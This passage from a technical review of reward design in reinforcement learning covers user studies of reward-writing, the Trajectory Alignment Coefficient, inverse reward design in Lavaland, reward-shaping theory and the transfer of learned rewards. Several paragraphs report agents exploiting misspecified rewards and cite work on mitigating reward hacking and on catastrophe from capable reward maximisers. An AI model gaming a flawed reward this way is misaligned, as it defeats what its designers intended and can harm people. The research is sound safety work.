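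P20 tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN agents averaged 28 steps without hunger per run, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which they averaged 0.2. In the simple estimate the two rewards are almost the same, since the trip to the food stops being worthwhile at 45 steps for one and 43 for the other. The main difference is that the second set of numbers is roughly a hundred times larger. Neural networks can be sensitive to the size of the reward, which may explain the drop, and the task description includes no guidance on what size to use.

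The 68% figure is probably too high an estimate of overfitting. An earlier reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, or only four per run. Averages over ten agents can shift by more than that, and each participant's final choice had to hold up against several earlier rewards with three algorithms. The researchers also excluded the algorithm the participant had used. The submitted reward might have been the best choice for that algorithm, and participants were competing to train the best single agent, so they had no reason to care about other algorithms.

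The results favor rewards that simply state the task more than the word "overfitting" suggests. Among the 107 rewards written by participants, the best one for both PPO and A2C was [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric itself. Among the 5,196, the best for Q-learning at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the same metric shifted and rescaled. Muslimani and colleagues later trained agents on a selection of rewards with three table-based algorithms and many settings. The two highest averages came from [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] and [0, 0, 10, 10], which are also shifted or rescaled versions of the metric, with 52 and 50 steps without hunger per run at the end of training. The reward [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], which gives a hungry agent 0.2 for having drunk, averaged 1.6. Under that reward, the trip to the food is worthwhile at any distance on the grid, so the learners probably found the steady 0.2 at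 the water first and seldom explored far enough to find anything better.

In this task, a designer could write a reward that was both faithful to the task and easy to learn from. That may not hold in larger environments, where an agent moving at random might never reach the food. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then change the second version and still judge the result by the first.

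The evidence comes from one task. Of the 30 participants, 29 were students, seven of them undergraduates. An hour is much less than a professional would spend, and more time would presumably have helped. But a professional rarely has only four numbers to set, and usually can't calculate the optimal policy for every layout to see whether a reward is valid. There also isn't always an agreed metric to check the reward against, as with comfort in the driving audit.

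### Checking a reward against ranked runs

Most of the practitioners in the survey judged a reward by training an agent and watching it, which takes time and shows only what one learner does in one layout. Muslimani and colleagues propose checking the reward before any training. A person who knows the task ranks some example runs, or says which run in each pair is better. Software adds up the reward for each run and compares the two orderings using Kendall's tau. They call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

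(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement.

For example, the driving reward from Knox's slides ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car, while most people would rank it below. Adding a safe arrival and a certain crash makes four options, or six pairs. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

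In their first test, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards, mostly taken from the earlier study, and asked which reward in each pair would train the better agent. The participants also saw 12 runs, ranked by the task metric in place of an expert. With only the rewards and the ranked runs, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time. This suggests that people find it hard to judge a reward even when it has just four numbers and they haven't written it themselves.

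The coefficient could also reveal a reward that is valid only in some layouts, without anyone having to try the others. Take P23's reward again. A run spent entirely at the water earns 200 × 0.5 = 100. A clumsy run with 40 steps of eating, 60 steps hungry but not thirsty and 100 steps hungry and thirsty earns 40 + 30 − 5 = 65. The task metric prefers the clumsy run, by 40 steps to none, and the reward prefers the other. Both runs are possible when the food is close, so the mistake is visible there, although an agent trained in that layout behaves perfectly well. (This example is not in the papers.)

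However, someone has to include such a run among the examples. Twelve runs form 66 pairs, and a single wrongly ranked pair lowers the coefficient only from 1 to 0.97. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ widely in behaviour. They got theirs from partly trained agents, all in one fixed layout.

### Tuning eight weights with the coefficient

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward has eight terms, including distance to the pad, tilt, use of each engine, crashing and landing safely. All 11 practitioners had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work.

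One of the researchers acted as the expert, watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. Every time they changed a weight, the software showed them the new total reward for both runs in each pair. Six participants, chosen at random, also saw the coefficient. Nobody trained an agent during the session.

Afterwards the researchers trained five agents on each submitted reward and tested them in 125 landings. Agents trained on rewards written with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for rewards written without it. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. They still changed the weights 44 times on average, while the other group changed them 50 times.

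Most of the rewards either worked almost perfectly or failed completely, which the averages don't show. Without the coefficient, one of the five rewards led to success in 99% of landings and the other four in none. With it, three of the six led to success in at least 99% of landings, and the others in 60%, 17% and none. The difference between the groups is barely significant (one-sided p = 0.042), and replacing one or two participants could have changed the result.

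Three participants gave a term the wrong sign, and their rewards had the three lowest coefficients of the 11 (0.24, 0.41 and 0.42). Two of them rewarded the spacecraft for moving away from the pad, and one rewarded it for crashing. None of the three rewards produced a landing on the pad. Among the other eight, the coefficient predicted success poorly. A reward with a coefficient of 0.62 led to success every time, while one with 0.68 never did.

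One participant who saw the coefficient set seven weights to zero and gave 1,000 for a safe landing. This reward is close to a plain statement of the task, although a safe landing can also happen outside the flags. Its coefficient was 0.73, higher than those of two rewards that worked almost perfectly, but agents trained on it reached the pad only 17% of the time. Some of the failures may have occurred because the reward ignored the flags. The agents also probably had little to learn from, because a learner seldom lands safely by accident. The coefficient measures how well a reward ranks finished runs, so a high value doesn't show that a learner will ever produce a good one.

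Muslimani and colleagues also wrote a smooth version of the coefficient that software can maximise by adjusting the weights, so that people don't have to tune them. Using the expert's 148 choices, the software found weights that led to success in 70% of landings on average, compared with 100% for the simulator's own reward.

They tried the same method in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where they learned the weight for progress along the track from laps by 19 cars. Agents trained with that weight then drove all 552 cars in the game, and their best laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for agents trained with the default reward. So a weight learned from a few cars also suited many others that handle differently, though the agents had trained on all 552 cars and every lap was on the same track.

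## Rewards that meet terrain absent from the design environment

In Hungry Thirsty, the food and water moved from run to run, but every layout contained the same kinds of things, namely food, water and walls. A robot outdoors may come across something its designer never thought about. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works on test maps that contain only dirt, grass and a target, but after deployment the robot encounters lava.

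Alice's reward has no meaningful value for lava. If the reward is a list of terrain weights, the robot treats lava as ordinary ground. If a trained classifier identifies terrain types, it has to put lava into one of the categories it knows, possibly "target". More tuning on the original maps wouldn't reveal the fault, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on maps without lava.

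Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse reward design, in which the robot works out which other rewards would have served Alice equally well in the environment she wrote hers for. They thereby concede much to Littman and colleagues, since the robot relies on the reward values only in the environment where Alice tried them. The specification then consists of the reward and a model of the design environment.

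### Weighing the written reward as evidence

The reward for a run is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the design environment is good by her own standards. As a formula, the probability that she writes the weights w̃ when she really wants w is

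P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β · S(w̃; w, M)) / Z(w)

- M is the design environment, without a reward.
- S(w̃; w, M) is the average total reward, counted with the weights w, that a robot earns in M when it acts on w̃.
- β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. At 0 she picks one at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best.
- Z(w) is the normalising term. It adds up exp(β · S(w′; w, M)) over every reward w′ that Alice could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

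By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate w given the written reward is then proportional to P(w̃ | w, M) · P(w), where P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone has seen what Alice wrote.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each w′ in the sum requires planning a robot's behaviour under it. Five weights with ten possible values each give 100,000 planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of rewards. The other sums over possible runs instead, which amounts to treating the robot's behaviour under the written reward as β demonstrations of what Alice wants.

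### An example with two terrain weights

Suppose each step costs 1, and the robot has to infer the weights for grass and lava. The weight for a grass cell is either 0 or −3, and the weight for a lava cell is −10, 0 or 10. All six combinations are equally likely at first, and Alice can write any of them. (This example is not in the paper.)

On the design map, a four-step route crosses two grass cells and an eight-step route stays on dirt. Alice sets the reward for grass to −3 and leaves lava at 0. The robot takes the dirt route because its total reward is −8, compared with −4 − 6 = −10 for the grass route.

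If she wants −3 for grass, then with β = 1 she had an 88% chance of writing a reward that leads to the dirt route. If she wants 0, the grass route is worth −4 and her chance of writing such a reward was 1.8%. The robot can therefore be about 98% sure that the grass weight is −3. This conclusion depends on the normalising term Z(w), because the dirt route is worth −8 under both candidates and they would otherwise look equally likely.

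The design map contains no lava, so the three lava weights, including the 0 that Alice wrote, remain equally likely at one third each.

Now suppose that on the deployment map the short route crosses one cell of lava and no grass.

| Lava weight | Short route, across lava | Dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the candidates also crosses it, because the average lava weight is 0 and the short route is worth −4 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, in which the robot chooses the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −14 for the short route and −8 for the dirt route, so the robot stays on the dirt.

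This caution can lower the robot's return. If the unfamiliar cell were a pot of gold worth 10, avoiding it would give the robot a return of −8 instead of 6. If every route to the target crossed the new terrain and a run lasted ten steps, standing still would return −10 and crossing could return −14, so the robot would stay where it was even if the terrain were gravel.

The protection also depends on distance. If the dirt route takes fifteen steps, the worst case is −14 for crossing the lava and −15 for staying on the dirt, so the cautious robot crosses the lava. The lowest lava weight in the prior therefore has the same weakness as the fork robot's penalty for a scuff.

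### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Software wrote the rewards in place of a human designer, and the researchers measured the share of runs that entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In another version, it had two sensors whose readings matched on the design map. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava. The design map did not show which sensor the reward should rely on, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

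Two harder versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version used a linear reward fitted to these values on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The other used a classifier trained on those terrains and assigned the values to its outputs.

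Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than those using literal planning. Results with the fitted linear reward were close to those of the simple versions. Every method did worse with the classifier, because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target and the robot could reason only about the labels.

These results show that the robot can avoid lava without anyone mentioning it. They are weaker evidence that it remains useful, because a robot that never moved would also avoid lava.

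When planning, taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole run. The robot works with a limited sample of candidate rewards. The per-step version works if each kind of bad terrain is penalised by at least one candidate, whereas the whole-run version needs a single candidate that penalises every kind. Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as a reward of zero. Setting zero at the average behaviour on the design map worked best. This favours familiar kinds of run, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it worked because the test maps were similar to the design map.

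### One reward for each environment

When a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, as in the method of Ratner and colleagues, the software combines them by multiplying the evidence:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

The fork robot shows why this could help. From the scuff penalty of 0.3 in the house with the six-step detour, the software infers only that the right penalty is probably above 0.24. If the designer writes 0.6 for the house with the twelve-step detour, the software infers that the right penalty is probably above 0.55. A penalty above 0.55 explains both numbers, even though they seem to contradict each other.

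Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with the usual practice of tuning one joint reward for all of them. They recruited 30 people online for a grid-world task with five environments, and another 60 to set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Everyone tried both methods. Designing separate rewards took about half the time and led to 69.8% less regret on average in new environments. Regret is how far the true reward the robot earned fell short of the most it could have earned. Participants also rated the separate method 84.6% higher for ease of use.

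Some of the gain could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the joint rewards. This improved the joint rewards, but the separate rewards still led to significantly less regret.

In further grid-world studies with a wider range of environments, separate design had a smaller advantage, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, the designer still had to set every weight for each environment. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

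In easy environments, where many different rewards produced the right path, people finished sooner, but their answers carried less information and the final rewards did worse on new maps.

All the participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so the studies tested whether people could find reward values that produce a known behaviour. Real designers also have to decide what the behaviour should be. Writing more rewards also doesn't help with lava if none of the environments contains it.

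### Searching for environments that expose a flaw

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses software to choose which environment the designer should see next. The software keeps a set of candidate rewards, considers many possible environments, and picks the one where the designer's revision should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. The designer then revises the reward for that environment, and the process repeats.

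The expected reduction in uncertainty is easy to calculate in the two-terrain example. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Three equally likely lava weights amount to 1.58 bits. If the software proposes the deployment map and Alice answers without error, a reward that avoids the lava leaves only −10 possible, while one that crosses it leaves 0 and 10. On average, 0.67 bits remain, so the map reduces uncertainty by about 0.92 bits. Another map without lava can reduce only the small remaining uncertainty about grass, by at most 0.14 bits.

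He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six terms. The software could draw on 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones during development, and the researchers sampled from another 91,000 to test the results. With simulated designers, the method led to less regret than choosing arrangements at random or choosing those where obstacles were closest to the car.

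They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards over four rounds. The experts had no agreed true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards written with the software's help led to the fewest violations. Some of the most useful arrangements looked easy, including a fairly empty road where the car crashed under the current reward. In others the car broke no rules but only narrowly avoided a collision, so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

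Each proposal required comparing 500 candidate rewards in 64 arrangements, or 32,000 planning problems, and took four minutes. That was possible because the simulator was simple and could plan hundreds of routes at once. He and Dragan acknowledge that the search would be impractical if each problem needed its own reinforcement-learning run. The software would then be doing the repeated learning that Littman and colleagues object to.

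The search can find only what the development environments contain. The software would propose a lava map only if someone had put lava into the simulator. He and Dragan say their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet after deployment. Their test nearly met this condition, because the deployment arrangements used the same kinds of objects in a narrower range of positions than the development ones.

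Sometimes the missing preference concerns something already present in the design environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking program. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Her reward shows that the $7 flight is best, but not how she would rank the others. The program therefore offers her two rewards, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes overnight flights.

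In simulations, as few as five questions, each offering a small random set of choices, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The method doesn't need a new environment, but its list must include the relevant feature, such as an overnight flight.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It changes the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, and asks people which of two robot routes they prefer, where each route is produced by a different candidate reward. In a study with 25 participants, after six answers per task, the inferred rewards had a median correlation with the true ones of 0.97 in a tabletop task and 0.78 in street navigation. A method that showed random routes in random environments reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the tabletop difference was not statistically significant.

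Comparing routes is easier than writing numbers, so this removes one source of error. The software still searches a list of terrains that somebody supplied, and it assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### Terrain that the features cannot describe

Inverse reward design can make a robot cautious about lava only if lava looks different to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland encoded each terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what Alice wants. The right reward would then be missing from the candidates, and better inference could not recover it. If a designer notices a missing feature, He and Dragan's software can add it, but it then has to re-evaluate all the earlier rewards with the new feature's weight unspecified.

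*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model so that a robot can apply its existing reward to unfamiliar objects without retraining. The language model first describes the purpose behind some demonstrations, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets an unfamiliar object, the model matches it to a familiar one that serves the same purpose. For instance, it treats modelling clay as a paintbrush and a toothbrush as irrelevant. In four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, *GIFT* was more accurate than matching by appearance or by name at predicting which of two runs a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% in two tasks and 7% in the other two.

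This lets the robot use new things as well as avoid them, which worst-case planning does not. But the weight a new thing gets depends on what the model matches it to. If the model in the two-terrain example matched lava to grass, a lava cell would get a weight of −3. The short route would then be worth −7, against −8 for the dirt route, and the robot would cross the lava. The method doesn't yet make the robot more cautious when a match is uncertain, and it needs a person or another system to describe each object in words.

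### A designer who makes mistakes

The inference also assumes that Alice's reward works well where she wrote it. Even in the easy layouts of Hungry Thirsty, five of the 30 experts' rewards failed this test. Suppose that in the two-terrain example Alice wants −3 for grass but mistakenly writes 0, and the robot crosses the grass. The software then gives the true grass weight a probability of 11% if β = 1 and less than 0.01% if β = 5. A high β makes good rewards more informative and bad ones more misleading, and the designer's reliability is seldom known.

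Real mistakes may also follow a pattern that the formula doesn't capture, as when most of the experts ignored how rewards add up over time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic errors as future work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes one pattern, in which the written reward overrates bad behaviour but does not underrate good behaviour. Forgetting lava fits this assumption, but forgetting a pot of gold violates it by underrating good behaviour. The method corrects the reward using people's preferences between runs. It still did better than other repair methods in a small grid world where the written reward was too pessimistic.

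Other recent work also treats the reward as uncertain but uses that uncertainty differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. It needs no model of how a designer writes rewards, but the correlation threshold is another number to choose. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the learning updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong. This is milder than planning for the worst case and should block useful behaviour less often, but it also gives less protection if the one wrong value is the reward for lava.

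Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about any fixed reward for outcomes. They treat the specified reward as a message of limited length that describes the true reward and is written without knowledge of the environment where the agent will act. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the specified reward causes a catastrophe unless the message is impractically long. Limiting the agent's capabilities avoids the catastrophe.

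How far the argument applies depends on how complicated the true reward is. In the two-terrain example, specifying the lava weight takes 1.58 bits, and a hundred unforeseen terrains of the same kind would take only 158 bits. A designer could reasonably supply that much information, provided the true reward is a weighted sum and somebody can list the terrains.

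## Learned rewards moved to an environment with different dynamics

Inverse reward design starts from a reward function that someone has written, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers one from demonstrations of the task by a person, called the expert. Under the inferred reward function, the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or close to it. The owner of the fork robot could steer it by remote control from the dishwasher to the drawer a few times instead of choosing a penalty for a scuff.

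The robot could also copy her moves directly, which researchers call behavioural cloning, but the copied policy would be specific to the house where she gave the demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can in principle transfer to new dynamics, because it describes what the expert was trying to achieve. If this worked reliably, the owner would get an environment-independent specification without setting any numbers.

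### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's move from location A to location B could mean that it likes B or that it dislikes A. The difference matters if a third location, C, opens up next to A, because an agent that likes B still goes to B, while one that only dislikes A may stop at C.

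In the extreme case, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour. Much of the recent work rules this out by assuming that the expert acts somewhat randomly but picks better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and η describes how consistent the expert is. Under this assumption, the expert's choices reveal how strong her preferences are as well as their order. For example, if η is 1 and the owner takes the detour 88% of the time and the narrow passage 12%, the detour must be worth about 2 more to her than the passage.

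Even so, they don't determine the reward. Shehab and colleagues use a formula from *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, that lists every reward consistent with a known policy π. With η = 1 and the time subscripts left out, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. ν can be any function, and each choice gives a different reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. More demonstrations in the same environment can't narrow the choice.

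### The shaping theorem

Designers already knew the expression ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)] in another form. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping rewards a designer can safely add. Take any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and add this to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run that starts in s₀, the discounted additions come to

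[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run ends, the final state's potential must be 0. The total depends only on the starting state, so it doesn't change how policies rank. The calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so adding the potentials doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment.

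Suppose the fork robot is three steps from the drawer, a delivery earns 1 and γ is 0.99. If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the drawer and no penalty for a step back, pacing back and forth becomes optimal. Pacing forever earns about 5.0, while walking straight to the drawer earns about 1.3. If the designer instead sets Φ to −0.1 times the distance to the drawer, a step forward earns about 0.1 and a step back loses about 0.1. Pacing forever and walking straight to the drawer then add the same total, 0.3.

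By the theorem's converse, any shaping reward that lacks this form changes the optimal policy for some dynamics and some original reward. Such a reward may do no harm in a particular environment, but a designer who doesn't know the dynamics has no guarantee of that. P23's bonus for not being thirsty in Hungry Thirsty was a shaping reward of this kind, and it did harm only when the food was far away.

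### How a learned reward absorbs the old dynamics

Even if all the rewards that explain a demonstration differ only by shaping, the choice between them can still matter when the dynamics change. Software often stores the reward as one number for each state and action, and that number includes the average potential of the next state under the old dynamics. The theorem would make the choice unimportant if the software instead stored Φ and recalculated the shaping term from the state the robot reached.

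A small example, which is not from the papers, shows the problem. A robot stands in a hall with two buttons. The right button takes it to the goal, where it stays permanently, and the left button leaves it in the hall. The owner wants it at the goal, so the true reward is 1 for each step there and 0 for each step in the hall, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

Shaping with Φ = 10 at the goal and 0 in the hall changes the reward for a step at the goal to 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The reward for pressing right in the hall becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and pressing left still earns 0. The shaped reward is therefore 9 for pressing right in the hall and 0 for everything else, and it explains the owner's demonstrations exactly as well as the true reward does.

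Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that the left button leads to the goal.

| Reward | Press right for ever (stay in the hall) | Press left (go to the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step at the goal | 0 | 9 |
| 9 for pressing right in the hall | 90 | 0 |

The robot learns to press left with the true reward, but with the other reward it stands in the hall and presses right forever. If the software had recalculated the shaping term after the swap, as the theorem requires, the 9 would have moved to the left button.

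Some methods learn the long-run value of each action and then calculate the reward from it. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, argue that these methods transfer badly because the long-run value mixes the reward with the dynamics. Their method learns the reward as a separate function. That removes one source of the mixing, but a separate function of states and actions can still contain the 9 for pressing right.

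### Keeping only the part that depends on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine try to separate the two parts during learning. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner adjusts its behaviour until the classifier can't. The classifier scores each step with a function of the form

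f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h is the potential. When the robot moves to a new environment, the designer discards h and trains the robot on g.

A state-only reward has no place to store a bonus for pressing right. In the button example, shaping can turn one state-only reward into another only if it adds the same amount for both buttons:

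0.9Φ(goal) − Φ(hall) = 0.9Φ(hall) − Φ(hall)

This forces Φ(goal) = Φ(hall), so the only change still possible is adding the same constant everywhere. Likewise, in larger environments with deterministic dynamics, two states that the robot can reach in one step from the same state must have equal potentials. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine's guarantee of recovering the reward up to a constant requires these connections, deterministic dynamics, and a true reward that depends only on the state.

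The connections can be missing in ordinary environments. A robot that has to move one square at every step on a chessboard alternates between black and white, so no chain joins the two colours. A potential of 1 on black and 0 on white then adds −1 to the reward on every black square and 0.9 on every white one. This doesn't change the robot's best behaviour as long as it has to keep moving. If the robot is later fitted with a brake, the added reward gives it a reason to park on a white square.

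The leftover constant is harmless when all runs have the same length, but if a run ends at the goal, a positive constant gives the robot a reason to arrive late.

Fu, Luo and Levine tested transfer in a maze with a different arrangement of walls and on a simulated four-legged "ant" with some of its legs disabled. Their state-only rewards transferred in both tests, but rewards that could also depend on the action did not. The button example predicts this result, since an ant with fewer working legs has to reach the same place with different movements.

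A state-only reward fails, however, when the task concerns how the robot does something. Suppose the owner wants the drawer closed gently, and the state records only whether it is open or closed. A gentle push and a slam lead to the same state, so every state-only reward gives both the same score. The designer could add the drawer's speed to the state, but only if she thinks of it in advance, and learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid having to list such things. The owner might even care which button the robot presses, perhaps because the left one rings a bell. A reward that depends on the button would then be closer to what the owner wants than a state-only reward.

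### Transfer tests with small changes

Shehab and colleagues use another way to choose among the rewards that fit. They study rewards that change over time and look for one built from as few underlying features as possible. Their test environment is a 5 × 5 grid with a home in one corner and water at the bottom. The agent's interest in each drifts during a run of 50 steps, and wind sometimes blows the agent off course.

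They learned a reward in the open grid and then computed the best policy for it in two altered grids, one with extra walls and one with sticky cells, where any action left the agent in place 80% of the time. They scored each policy by how likely it was to choose the actions of an agent that follows the true reward. The table gives the logarithm of that likelihood, so values closer to 0 are better.

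| Policy | Extra walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best for the learned reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Best for a time-invariant reward learned by an earlier method | −1.324 | −1.328 |

A policy trained on the learned reward scores almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but so does the old policy, which does not account for the walls or the sticky cells. If the scores are averages per action, as their size suggests, choosing among the five actions at random would score −1.61. The old policy would then already close 90% of the gap between random choice and the best policy in the grid with walls, and 79% in the grid with sticky cells, leaving little for a transferable reward to gain.

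The last row suggests that restricting a reward to states doesn't help much if another assumption is wrong. The true reward in this test depended only on the state and the time, and the earlier method, which was given the true features, also produced a state-only reward. It still did worse in both grids than the unchanged policy, presumably because it assumed that the reward was constant over time.

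For the transfer test, Shehab and colleagues also gave their software the expert's exact policy, which no real demonstrator could provide. In a related experiment on detecting when a reward changes, their method needed 8 million demonstrated runs to find all five changes every time, and it found about one with 200,000 runs.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer in Lunar Lander. They learned a reward in still air, added random wind, and trained a new policy on the same reward. They show pictures of individual landings, most of them successful, and describe the policy as generally robust despite some failures.

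Wind and sticky cells change how reliably an action works, but "left" is still the action for moving left and the engines still push in the same directions. A reward for pressing the correct button would still work after these changes, so the tests can't distinguish it from a reward that describes the goal.

### How many environments, and how different

In the button example, the owner only needs to demonstrate the task in one more house, where the wires are swapped. She mostly presses left there, which a reward for pressing right can't explain. Solving the equations for both houses together determines the reward up to a constant, even though the reward may depend on the button as well as the state. So if she presses right in both houses instead, the software can learn that she cares about the button.

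Villin and colleagues credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, among others, with the general result that demonstrations in as few as two environments can determine the reward up to a constant. This holds when the environments' dynamics differ enough and the expert's policy is known exactly and chooses actions with the randomness described above.

The proviso matters because real demonstrations are limited. Suppose that, instead of swapped wires, the second house has a right button that works nine times out of ten. In the hall, an expert with η = 1 would press right 78% of the time under the true reward and 80% under the false one. (This calculation is not in the papers.) Telling these apart would take well over a thousand presses. In the house with swapped wires, a left press is so unlikely under the false reward that a single one is enough to tell the two rewards apart.

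*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, measures the difference between environments as an angle. In any environment, some changes to the reward don't affect the expert's behaviour. These include shaping and any change confined to unreachable states. Such undetectable changes form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. If the subspaces of two environments coincide, a reward learned in one works in the other. The wider the largest angle between them, the more an error that was undetectable in the first environment can affect behaviour in the second.

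Villin and colleagues, who include Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, derive a bound on how much return a robot can lose by following the learned reward in a new environment. For a single training environment, and where the two subspaces have the same dimension, it has roughly this form:

loss ≤ A/N + C · B² · sin²α

- N is the number of demonstrations.
- α is the largest angle between the two subspaces.
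- B is the largest size the reward weights can have.
- A and C depend on the environments, and C is larger where the best behaviour is more sensitive to the reward.

More demonstrations in the same kitchen shrink the first term but don't change the second. At an angle of 10 degrees, sin²α is 0.03, and at 45 degrees it is 0.5. The two terms together give an upper bound, so a particular reward may transfer better. With several training environments, the second term covers only the reward changes that are undetectable in all of them, and it is zero when none of those changes matters in the new environment.

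### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Changing the environment is sometimes easier than getting another demonstration from an expert. A robotics laboratory, for example, can alter the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the software choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list.

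The method has two phases. In a warm-up, the expert demonstrates the task in each environment in turn until the software has a rough estimate of the reward. The software then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward, and picks the environment where behaviour would respond most to the changes that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

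The paper proves that after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. The rate depends on how many independent reward quantities the list can reveal, not on the list's length. The paper's bound for visiting environments in rotation grows with the list's length, so choosing environments actively is better in theory when there are more environments than independent reward quantities.

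To test this, they generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, in four kinds of sets with ten environments each:

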